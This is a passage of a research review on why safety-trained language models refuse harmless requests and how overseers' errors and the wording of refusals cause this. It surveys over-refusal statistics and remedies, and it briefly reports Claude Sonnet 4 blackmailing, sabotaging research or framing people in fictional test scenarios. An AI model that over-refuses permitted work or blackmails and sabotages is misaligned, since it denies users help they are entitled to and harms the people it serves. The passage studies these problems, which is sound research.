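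The researchers traced this to how they had collected their data. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* reply, so that the researchers could explore its weaknesses. A flat "I can't answer that" is hardly ever the more harmful of two replies, so it was almost always ranked as the better one. From this data, the models could learn what to avoid but little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

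Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem with more helpfulness prompts. They also found that reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons picked the more helpful reply far less often than chance would.

In *Constitutional AI*, published in December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) more directly attributed their earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant had often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Their new method replaced human labels for harm with a language model's judgements, based on about ten written principles. Crowdworkers comparing the finished models were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally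 harmless replies.

Neither account requires a rater to have made a mistake. A worker who correctly picked the more harmful reply every time would still have rewarded evasion, just as an overcautious worker would. The cause seems more likely to be a strict standard built into the question the workers had to answer. In early versions of the experiment, workers had to pick the least harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm, and some found this confusing and made errors.

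*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Mu, Helyar and colleagues, warned that raters with vague instructions may fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overly cautious. In its example of such a bias, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The example does not involve refusal.

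Their worst case of over-refusal came instead from a shortage of low-scoring refusals in the training data. The first model they trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Raters had scored four answers to each request, but the low-scoring answers included a refusal for only a third of the harmless requests. As a result, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. This imbalance could have arisen even if every rating was correct. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to make the trained model refuse everything. The researchers added a low-ranked refusal for each harmless request and trained a second model.

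The researchers compared this corrected model with one trained only to be helpful and one trained with their new method. In the new method, a language model checks whether simple statements about each answer are true, such as that it refuses or contains judgmental language, and fixed rules turn the results into a reward. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

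| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 1.9% |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 100% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 3.0% |

The raters behind the second row had detailed guidelines and months of practice, so vague instructions probably don't explain its 15.3%. They may still have been too strict. People marked 3,192 of the 5,871 training requests as deserving some kind of refusal, compared with 3,016 under the automated labels used for the rule-based model. But the two models also differed in how ratings became rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters' caution.

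Instructions to raters can also penalise evasion heavily. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, gives a refusal a score of 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step. Under the OpenAI guidelines, a short apology and refusal earned the top score of 7 when the request warranted refusal, and a long-winded refusal scored lower. A rater who moved between the two projects and kept her old scoring habits would make systematic errors without having changed her mind about what is harmful.

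### Changing the amount of safety data

Developers also teach refusal by example, mixing harmful requests and suitable refusals into the general training data. Several groups have varied how much of this data they include. They usually test the resulting models on harmful requests, ordinary requests, and *borderline* requests, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones ("How do I kill a Python process?").

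According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, false refusals became more common as the amount of safety data rose. With all the safety data included, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and a much larger share of borderline ones.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make harmful responses much less common without lowering scores on standard tests of ability. With 2,000, the model responded to more than half of 50 borderline questions with exaggerated caution, although it still responded to ordinary instructions.

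*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that the wording of the refusals mattered as much as their number. It used requests from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data, with three versions of each response: a stock refusal, an explanation of what is wrong with the request, and both together. The table gives the share of borderline requests from one test that Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer properly after training.

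| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |

With 2,048 stock refusals, the figure reached 84%. With explanations alone, adding more examples made no clear difference. All three columns use the same requests and the same verdict that the model should not comply, so the wording alone accounts for a difference of 47 percentage points at 1,024 examples. When wording can matter this much, it is hard to infer anything about an overseer's accuracy from how often her model refuses.

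The extra stock refusals barely reduced compliance with plainly harmful requests, which in one test fell from 3% after 256 examples to 1% after 2,048. More examples might help against requests that disguise their purpose, since the model trained on 256 stock refusals still complied about a quarter of the time on four tests that include such attacks.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed three models through training on a fixed mix of 1,000 safety examples and 20,000 general ones. Refusals of harmful and borderline requests rose together. Training also affected responses to ordinary requests, at least for a while. In the smallest model, the probability of a stock refusal to an ordinary request reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. The model would usually still have answered, but a small change in the prompt could have made it refuse.

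*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports the largest jump in false refusals, in a model trained to refuse harmful political prompts. In the strongest version, false refusals on a borderline test rose from 2% to 74%, while unsafe behaviour on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. The safety gain is hard to interpret because a model that refuses nearly everything also passes a safety test.

The effect of a given amount of safety data depends on the model and on the rest of the training data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to be similarly safe. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Adding borderline requests with proper answers to the training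 data can reduce that trade-off.

### Changing how often the labels are wrong

These experiments vary the number of refusals a model learns from, not the share that are mistaken. Suppose 2% of the refusals in a data set are responses to harmless requests. Increasing the number of refusals from 100 to 2,000 then adds 38 mistaken ones, from 2 to 40, and 1,862 correct ones, from 98 to 1,960. If the model refuses more borderline requests afterward, either the mistaken refusals or the correct ones could be the cause.

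Some of the published examples look mistaken. In the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data, one response declines to list the worst insults, a request that is rude but hardly dangerous. Kim and Kim print a training example in which the user asks what happens if you put a fork in a microwave. The response declines to give instructions for doing so, then explains the consequences anyway. Bianchi and colleagues generated their responses with GPT-3.5 and reviewed them by hand, but a safe response can still refuse a harmless request.

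A direct test would keep the number of examples fixed and replace a known share of good answers with refusals. It should also compare replacements scattered at random with the same number concentrated on one topic, because the experiments with verifiers suggest the two would have different effects.

In an OpenAI experiment that comes close to a direct test, Mu and colleagues trained the same model on the same safety prompts with graders of four sizes. The graders averaged 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% accuracy on the statements they had to check. With more accurate graders, the model refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. The reward from the small graders seemed mostly to encourage refusal.

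This is good evidence that an overseer's errors can cause over-refusal, since the overseer was the variable the researchers changed. It does not measure the effect of a single false alarm, because the accuracy figures combine false alarms with misses, and a larger grader probably also makes different kinds of mistakes. The errors evidently favoured refusal, since evenly balanced errors would be expected to reduce safety too.

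### What a refusal rate measures

The standard test of over-refusal is *XSTest* (2023), a set of hand-written prompts that includes 250 borderline ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the borderline prompts in 2023 and partly refused another 2%. A Mistral model fully refused 0.8% and partly refused another 0.8%. With a safety instruction before each prompt, the same Mistral model fully refused 9.6% and partly refused 9.2%. The model was not trained between the two tests, so none of the increase could have come from an overseer's mistakes in training.

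Later researchers used the same prompts but counted refusals differently. Kim and Kim had a language model judge each response, and they counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply. They tested the following open models, all released in 2024, without modifying them.

| Model | Borderline *XSTest* prompts not properly answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
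| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 69% |

The models that answered more borderline prompts also answered more harmful ones, so a low refusal rate is not always a good result. These models are small and two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Lu and colleagues count refusals by searching responses for typical phrases. This takes little effort, but it can mislabel responses. The list they used to estimate refusal probabilities includes "No," and "It is illegal", either of which can begin a good answer. A phrase search can also miss responses that give no help but avoid the usual wording.

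The choice of prompts matters at least as much as how refusals are counted. Lu and colleagues ran five tests on each of the three models they had trained with 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the percentage of borderline requests the models refused.

| Test | Requests | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XSTest* | 250 | 27% | 34% | 21% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | 12% | 13% | 6% |
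| OR-Bench | 1,319 | 28% | 66% | 41% |
| OKTest | 300 | 25% | 13% | 11% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | 25% | 20% | 15% |

Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of the requests in two of the tests and 66% in another. The larger Qwen model refused more than twice as often as the smaller one on OR-Bench, but about half as often on OKTest. Language models wrote the OR-Bench requests and other language models checked them, so some may deserve a refusal, which would make their labels mistaken.

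Most of these tests consist of single questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds conversations with several turns. In one example, a user is practising a language, and the model refuses a harmless prompt after following similar instructions earlier in the conversation. A model that does well on isolated questions can therefore still be brittle when the context changes.

### False alarms in the count of refusals

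Programs that count refusals also make mistakes. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 models' answers to opinion-survey questions with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 864 questions, 29 dealt with subjects that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 47 were harmless, such as how important family is. Fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. The difference, 11.5 percentage points, is what the paper calls the *safety tax*. It averaged 7.3 points across all 26 models, which included versions from earlier stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a safety tax near zero.

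The researchers also tested whether the models retained information about the answers they withheld. When a model refuses, it still assigns some probability to each of the survey's answer options. On the sensitive questions, the average answer implied by these probabilities was closer to the human average than the answers the models gave openly. The withheld answers scored 0.718 and the open ones 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that training blocks this information without erasing it, but the difference in scores is small and vanished when they widened the sensitive group to 222 questions.

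OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after learning from example answers, 18.6% after learning from preferences, and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give did not become less accurate. But the raw model failed to answer 20.5% before any of this training, so some non-answers had nothing to do with an overseer. The later increase could have come from mistaken preferences or from correct ones that the model applied too broadly, and refusal rates alone are not enough to tell which.

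All these rates depend on an automated judge, a small language model that decided whether each response was a refusal. To check it, three people read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals. They found that 136 contained a real answer, so 27% of these labels were false alarms. Typically, the model being tested had said that it lacked survey data or personal opinions and then given a number anyway.

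Zahraei and colleagues then applied a set of rules to all 218,901 supposed refusals and flagged 36.5% as probably not refusals. The rules had flagged only 27.6% of the 500 responses that people read. A random sample of that size would very rarely differ this much from the full set, so the sample was probably unrepresentative. People had confirmed 89% of the flags in the sample, and if that rate holds for the full set, about a third of the supposed refusals were answers.

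Relabelling the flagged responses lowered the average safety tax only from 7.3 to 6.2 points. The tax is a difference between two refusal rates, so errors that are equally common on sensitive and harmless questions cancel out. For individual models, they did not always cancel. The tax fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic-specialised model that often gives long, hedged responses, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. These two models account for the entire drop in the average, and several others had a slightly larger tax after the correction. Leaving out the flagged responses slightly increased the difference between withheld and open answers, from 0.025 to 0.030.

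If a company used a judge with this fault to penalise refusals in training, the judge would also penalise a model for admitting uncertainty before answering. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the admission.

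## Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

Suppose a company trains a language model to refuse 1,000 requests, all of them harmful, so the overseers have raised no false alarms. The model may still decline to explain how to kill a Python process, even though nobody penalised it for answering that question. It must have carried the refusal over from the harmful requests.

Researchers have several explanations for why refusal spreads to harmless requests, and more than one may be right. In all of them, over-refusal can occur even when overseers make no mistakes. The explanations also help show how much damage a mistake does, since a wrong refusal can spread in the same ways as a right one.

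### Harmless words in harmful requests

Most of the words in a harmful request also appear in harmless ones. Someone who asks which cleaning products to mix to hurt a neighbour mentions cleaning products, mixing and a neighbour, all of which come up in innocent questions. If every training example about mixing cleaning products ends in a refusal, either the products or the wish to hurt someone could be the reason.

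In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this harmless remainder a *refusal trigger*. To extract triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each request in a safety training set and keep the rest. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They kept only the triggers that GPT-4o answered.

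GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger three times. The first version changed only the phrasing, the second could drop one object or action, and the third could drop several. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 without safety training, taught it to refuse the original harmful requests, and tested it on the harmless ones. One copy learned only from refusals. Another also learned from harmless examples with helpful answers, which got four times the weight of the refusals. The table shows how often each model refused.

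| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Mostly helpful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Same content, new phrasing | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| One element dropped | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Several elements dropped | 2% | 96% | 45% |

The copy that learned only from refusals refused nearly everything, so it provides little evidence about triggers. In the last column, refusals became rarer as the requests moved away from the harmful originals, as the trigger account predicts. Xue and colleagues also looked at the internal states of a Llama 2 model while it processed ordinary chat questions. In those states, the questions it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

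Triggers can't be the whole explanation, though. In a further test, after training on the harmful requests and about 22,000 general harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which share almost no wording with requests for help with a burglary. Something in this set-up probably made refusal spread unusually far, since the models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on a similar amount of general data still responded to ordinary instructions.

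### Spillover between similar prompts

Lu and colleagues offer an account that does not depend on particular words. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that changes the answer to one prompt shifts the answers to others. If the model trains on prompt x with answer y, the effect on another prompt x′ is roughly

```
change in P(y | x′)  ∝  K(x′, x)
```

Here K measures how much a weight change that alters the output for x also alters the output for x′. Training on one prompt has little effect on the other when K is near zero, but when K is high, a refusal learned for a harmful request also becomes more likely for the harmless one. Lu and colleagues apply the formula to the first word or word fragment of the answer, because an answer that begins "I'm sorry" rarely goes on to help.

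In estimates made throughout safety training for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts, K, the similarity between prompts, started high between the harmful and borderline groups and stayed about the same. The models learned to refuse, but training did not make the two groups less similar. These models had not been through safety training before, so the similarity presumably came from the text they first learned from, without any overseer's involvement.

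The same formula suggests that a false alarm could spread further among harmless requests than a correct refusal would. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects an answer about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless and about household safety, so K between it and other such questions is probably higher than K between those questions and a request to poison someone. Lu and colleagues did not test this, since all their refusals answered prompts from a set of harmful ones.

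### Stock refusals as a surface cue

The form of a refusal matters as well as the request it answers. Kim and Kim ran further experiments that help explain why leaving out the stock refusal reduced over-refusal so much. All the figures below come from the same borderline test of Llama-3.1-8B after training on 256 safety examples.

| Safety responses in training | Borderline requests not properly answered |
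|---|---|
| Stock refusal first, then explanation | 61% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 56% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then explanation | 45% |
| Stock refusal in the middle of the explanation | 42% |
| Stock refusal at the end | 40% |
| Explanation in general terms | 34% |
| Explanation only | 29% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 20% |

Surprisingly, a friendly phrase that refuses nothing (second row) did almost as much damage as a refusal. This is probably because the phrase opened every safety response, so it marked a request as dangerous. To use a fixed opening in the right places, a model has to classify the request before writing anything about it, and an alarming word is an easy clue. An explanation that names the requested action depends more on what the user asked.

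Kim and Kim tested for this reliance on alarming words by removing words from each prompt and measuring how the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. For the model that had learned stock refusals, the influential words merely sounded risky in 48 of 79 harmless prompts and were relevant to the meaning in only 7. For the model that had learned explanations alone, the influential words were relevant in 78.

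In another experiment, researchers picked five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five models, one per word, on the same 256 harmful requests. Each model's training responses used the stock refusal for the 51 or so requests containing its word and explanations for the rest. On harmless prompts containing its own word, a model gave a proper answer 61% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the other four models on the same prompts. The drop appeared for all five words, but it amounted to only three to eight of the 50 prompts for each word.

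A rater could create a systematic bias even if she judges every request correctly. If she answers harmful questions about chemicals with curt refusals and other harmful questions with careful explanations, the model may become over-cautious only about chemicals.

Stock refusals also have an effect without training, so changes to the model's weights cannot fully explain it. Kim and Kim placed five example conversations, two of them about safety, in the prompt of an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The model failed on 19% of borderline requests when the two safety examples contained explanations, and on 48% when they also contained a stock refusal.

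### When training on harmful requests favours refusal

Another explanation includes both the prompt and the wording of the answer in one calculation. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why models over-refuse even when their training data contains borderline requests with correct, helpful answers.

Part of the proposed explanation involves representations, the internal states that a model computes from a prompt, layer by layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, harmful and borderline prompts form separate clusters at layer 13 but increasingly overlap in later layers. The information needed to tell them apart seems to be present at layer 13 and then lost. This evidence is weak because it relies on judging the overlap by eye from two-dimensional plots. Meta had also already trained this model for safety, which could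 have caused the overlap.

The rest of their answer concerns optimisation. For a borderline request x, let m be the model's preference for refusing:

```
m  =  log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)
```

Each example in training produces a *gradient*, a list of the weight changes that would make its answer more likely. Let H be the average gradient from harmful requests with refusals, R the gradient from x with a refusal, and A the gradient from x with its helpful answer. After a small training step of size η on the harmful requests,

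```
change in m  ≈  η · ( R·H − A·H )
```

The dot product of two gradients is large when they change the weights in similar ways. If the gradient for refusing harmful requests is more similar to the gradient for refusing a particular harmless request than to the gradient for answering it, then training the model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one, however that request is labeled. These effects add up over training because the same few directions dominate the gradients of all harmful examples.

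Chen and colleagues checked this on 200 borderline prompts for each of three models. Between 70% and 84% of the prompts met their criterion for a push towards refusal. However, the predicted size of the push correlated only weakly with the change they measured (0.24 to 0.37). They do not think this mechanism is the only cause.

They also measured how much of the concentration in H comes from the repetitive wording of refusals. They attached the same 200 refusals to harmless prompts and calculated the share of the gradients' strength in the ten main directions.

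| Examples | Share in ten directions | Share after removing the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

The refusal text accounts for 28 of the 49 points between the bottom and top rows on the first measure, and 8 of 35 on the second. Stock wording therefore contributes to the tendency to refuse, as Kim and Kim's results would suggest, but the harmful prompts also contribute separately.

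### What a narrow rule might teach

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's January 2026 account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that training a model on a cautious rule might affect more than the behavior the rule covers. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. A model trained on this rule might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

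If the constitution's hypothesis is right, a few false alarms on one subject could make a model more defensive on every subject. A model that learned to recommend therapists too often, for example, might also start to hedge its answers about tax returns, because both habits protect the speaker. Under Lu and colleagues' account, by contrast, refusal spreads to prompts that resemble the training examples and fades as the resemblance does. Bai and colleagues' early assistants did recommend therapy too often, but the paper that reports this does not trace the habit's effects on other topics.

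Askell and Carlsmith call this Anthropic's present understanding and cite no experiment for it. They also claim separately that good judgement and a few well-explained rules generalise better than unexplained constraints. Some evidence supports this second claim.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well lowered the figure only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned openly about its values, the figure fell to about 3%.

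The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The rate of bad behaviour after training was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Examples of correct behaviour therefore did little by themselves, and the quality of their reasoning mattered a great deal.

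This supports teaching with reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether a cautious rule makes a model self-protective, and they did not measure refusals or needless warnings. One of their results fits poorly with the idea that narrow training has broad effects. Training on scenarios that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a wider automated audit. However, the effects of training towards good behaviour may spread differently from those of training towards excessive caution.

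Kim and Kim's experiments are more relevant, since they compare unexplained refusals with explanations and count over-refusals. Reliance on surface cues explains their results better than the hypothesis does. The results would fit the hypothesis if refusal sentences taught a model to protect itself, but "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage without protecting anyone.

None of these experiments measures the proposed generalisation directly. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same emotional conversations, one to always recommend professional help and the other to recommend it only when it would serve the person. Raters who did not know which copy was which would count the needless warnings in each copy's answers about tax, cooking and programming. If the first copy gave more, that would support the hypothesis.

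### Whether rewording changes the answer

Over-refusal is brittle in one sense because it depends on features that have nothing to do with harm. A stricter test of brittleness is to reword a harmless request without changing its meaning.

In their first set of rewrites, Xue and colleagues rephrased the triggers but kept the objects and actions in each request. The safety-trained Llama 3 model refused 71% of the triggers both before and after rephrasing. A Llama 2 model trained in a related way refused 67% before and 66% after. On average, then, the refusals depended on the objects and actions in the request and hardly at all on the phrasing.

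Llama 2 as Meta released it was more sensitive, refusing 22% of the triggers and 17% of the rephrased versions. GPT-4o may have made some requests sound milder when it rephrased them, but the content was supposed to stay the same, so a careful overseer would have treated both versions alike.

A model can also be sensitive to phrasing even when its overall refusal rate stays the same. If rephrasing turned 30 refusals into answers and 30 answers into refusals, the rate would not change, but 60 users would have received a different response for no good reason. Xue and colleagues report only overall rates. A proper test would count how many requests switch between refusal and answer when rephrased, and compare that number with how many switch when the model answers the same prompt twice.

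The later rewrites show that the refusals depended on something other than risk. In the filing-cabinet example, the second rewrite omits the assurance that the access is legal, which should make a careful reader slightly more wary. Yet on average the models refused the looser rewrites less often. This isn't evidence of brittleness, because dropping an object or an action changes the meaning.

Some models are also inconsistent when they try to be helpful within limits. *Safe completion* means giving the safe part of an answer and withholding the rest. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle images and text, OpenAI's GPT-5 family did this in only 7.9% of cases on average. The smallest model in the family had the highest rate, 12.9%, but was also the least consistent when the researchers altered the inputs. Newer models may behave differently.

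### Remedies and their cost in safety

A remedy is useful only if the model still refuses harmful requests, so each must be tested on both harmless and harmful ones. The table compares four remedies with a similar method that lacks the key component.

| Remedy and model | Compared with | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples with triggers, Llama 3 (Xue and colleagues) | General harmless examples | 57% → 21% | 1% → 8% |
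| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B (Lu and colleagues) | Borderline prompts added to ordinary training | 22.5% → 12% | 5% → 6% |
| Explanations only, Llama-3.1-8B (Kim and Kim) | Stock refusal and explanation | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Gradient correction and contrastive learning, Llama-2-7B (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary training on the same examples | 15% → 9% | 2% → 1% |

The rows use different tests and ways of counting, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The second row averages four tests whose prompts Lu and colleagues did not train on, and the fourth averages five. Kim and Kim count partial and overly cautious answers as refusals.

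Xue and colleagues trained their model on the triggers themselves, as harmless examples with helpful answers. Training on 248 of these worked better than training on about 22,000 general examples, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. The trained model still refused far more than it had before any safety training, when it refused 5% of the chat questions in the table. When the researchers replaced the triggers with looser rewrites, the model refused 55% of those questions but answered only 3% of the harmful requests. The triggers themselves therefore reduced refusals the most but also led the model to answer the most harmful requests. The increase in harmful requests answered was greater under reinforcement learning, where the share on one test rose from 8% to 25%.

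This method could partly correct overcautious labels. Suppose the training set pairs the question about dangerous mixtures of cleaning products with a mistaken refusal. GPT-4o would find little to remove, so nearly the same question would appear again with a helpful answer, which would counteract the refusal. The correction fails wherever GPT-4o is as cautious as the first overseer.

Lu and colleagues add a contrastive refinement stage before safety training, which pushes apart a model's internal states for harmful and borderline prompts. The measure K between the two groups then falls substantially, and later refusal training raises the probability of refusal for harmful prompts only. However, two of the three models gave somewhat worse answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a judge preferred the refined model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version 46% of the time.

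Chen and colleagues retested this method on three other models and found less benefit. Averaged over five borderline tests, it was between 2.5 points worse and 1.5 points better, depending on the model, than ordinary training on a set that included borderline requests with helpful answers. It was also slightly less safe. Ordinary training with 100 borderline examples among 500 raised the share of borderline requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 62% to 85%. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, adding 250 borderline prompts to about 21,000 other examples had made almost no difference for two of three models. The obvious difference is that borderline examples made up a fifth of Chen's data and about a hundredth of Lu's, though the models and prompts differed too.

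Contrastive refinement could make matters worse if the labels are overcautious. Someone must sort prompts into harmful and harmless before training starts. If harmless questions about chemicals go in the harmful group, the method moves them closer to real threats and further from the questions they resemble. Chen and colleagues' own method sorts prompts in the same way, but adds a correction that removes the part of borderline examples' gradients that lies along the main directions of refusal. It performed well in their tests, but it also takes the labels as given.

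A cruder approach is to give harmful examples less weight, which would weaken mistaken refusals along with correct ones. Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they halved the weight, the share of borderline requests the model answered rose by zero to four percentage points, depending on the test, while the share of harmful requests that got unsafe responses rose from 2% to 12%.

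**Explanations without refusal sentences.** The loss of safety in Kim and Kim's row appeared on one of two tests of direct harmful requests, and the other showed no change. On four tests with disguised requests, the model trained only on explanations complied 20% of the time, and the model that also learned stock refusals complied 21% of the time. Explanations that named the requested action reduced over-refusal further and left harmful compliance at 4% to 5%.

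An overcautious label would still do some harm under this method by teaching the model to warn users about a danger that isn't there. But the mistake should spread less, because the rater's explanation ties it to a particular action. Writing the explanation might also expose the error. For example, a rater who has to say what is wrong with a question about keeping cleaning products apart may notice that the question is harmless.

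**Safe completions.** OpenAI changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5, which replaces the choice between answering and refusing with

```
reward = helpfulness × safety
```

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score depends on how badly the answer breaks OpenAI's written policy, not on whether the user seems malicious. A refusal can earn some reward for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative.

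The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, one with a new method and the other to refuse. Outside reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful on 53% of prompts and the other on 30%. In automated grading, the new model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity slightly more often, although its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

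Much of the gain in helpfulness comes from better refusals rather than fewer refusals. On a four-point scale where a flat refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. However, the program that sorted requests by intent leaned towards caution, so some of the requests it labelled malicious may have been legitimate.

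Suppose a full answer about dangerous mixtures has a helpfulness of 1, general advice to read the labels has 0.5, and a refusal has 0.1. If an overcautious grader gives the full answer a safety score of 0.7 and the others 1, the full answer still scores highest under this method's formula, and the mistake does no harm. If she gives it 0.4, the general advice scores highest. The model then becomes vague about chemicals, which is a milder fault than refusing but harder to detect, because it doesn't show up in a count of refusals.

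A strict enough policy would still suppress good answers under this reward. OpenAI also revised its policy on illegal activity. Under the old version, the model refused requests that sought instructions for wrongdoing or closely resembled such requests. The new version bases the decision on whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. That revision could reduce over-refusal by itself, so the change in reward may not explain all of the improvement. The outside reviewers never saw the policy and judged safety for themselves, so their ratings are a partial check on the policy as well as on the model.

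## Estimating false alarms when the intervention hides the outcome

OpenAI's outside reviewers could judge a model's answers by reading them. A safety driver's takeover leaves less evidence. Ordinary logs can reveal her misses, such as when she lets the car carry on and it clips a kerb, but not her false alarms. If she takes the wheel, the log shows an uneventful drive whether she prevented a crash or interrupted a good manoeuvre.

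This is the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only released defendants can miss a court date, and they are not a random sample, because the judge chose them. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data come from the decision system that people want to evaluate.

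*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 bail cases in New York City, where judges are legally supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. If detention is the intervention, the released defendants who missed court are the misses. The false alarms are the detained defendants who would have appeared, and nobody knows how many of the 26.4% detained that includes.

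One way to guess what a detained defendant would have done is to use the average outcome of similar defendants who were released. Using this method, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could detain 42% fewer people with no more missed court dates. But judges see things that the records omit. In the researchers' example, a judge never releases young defendants with gang tattoos. The records then contain outcomes only for young defendants without tattoos, so those with tattoos look safer than they are. A similar guess about a safety driver would overstate her false alarms if she had reacted to something the sensors did not record, such as a pedestrian's glance.

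Medical researchers have long known a related problem as *verification bias*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease. If doctors give that test only to patients whose first test was positive, the hospital finds its false alarms but not its misses, which is the reverse of the driver's situation.

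### Letting a random sample through

The most direct remedy is to have the overseer flag actions as usual, then let a random sample of the flagged actions run anyway. This would be reckless on a public road, but engineers can run a coding assistant's blocked command in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system where damage does not matter, or continue an Atari game from a saved state. If they cannot run the action, they can have an expert review a random sample of the interventions later.

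Suppose an overseer intervenes 1,000 times and leaves 20,000 actions alone. Engineers pick 100 of the interventions at random, run the blocked actions in a sandbox and find that 70 do no harm. The estimated false share of interventions is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of

```
1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100)  ≈  0.09
```

or 9 percentage points. If the logs also show that 1% of the untouched actions did harm, the engineers can fill in all four outcomes.

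| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer intervened | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Overseer stayed silent | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The false-alarm rate is 700/20,500, or 3.4%. The margin of error on the false share puts it between 3.0% and 3.8%.

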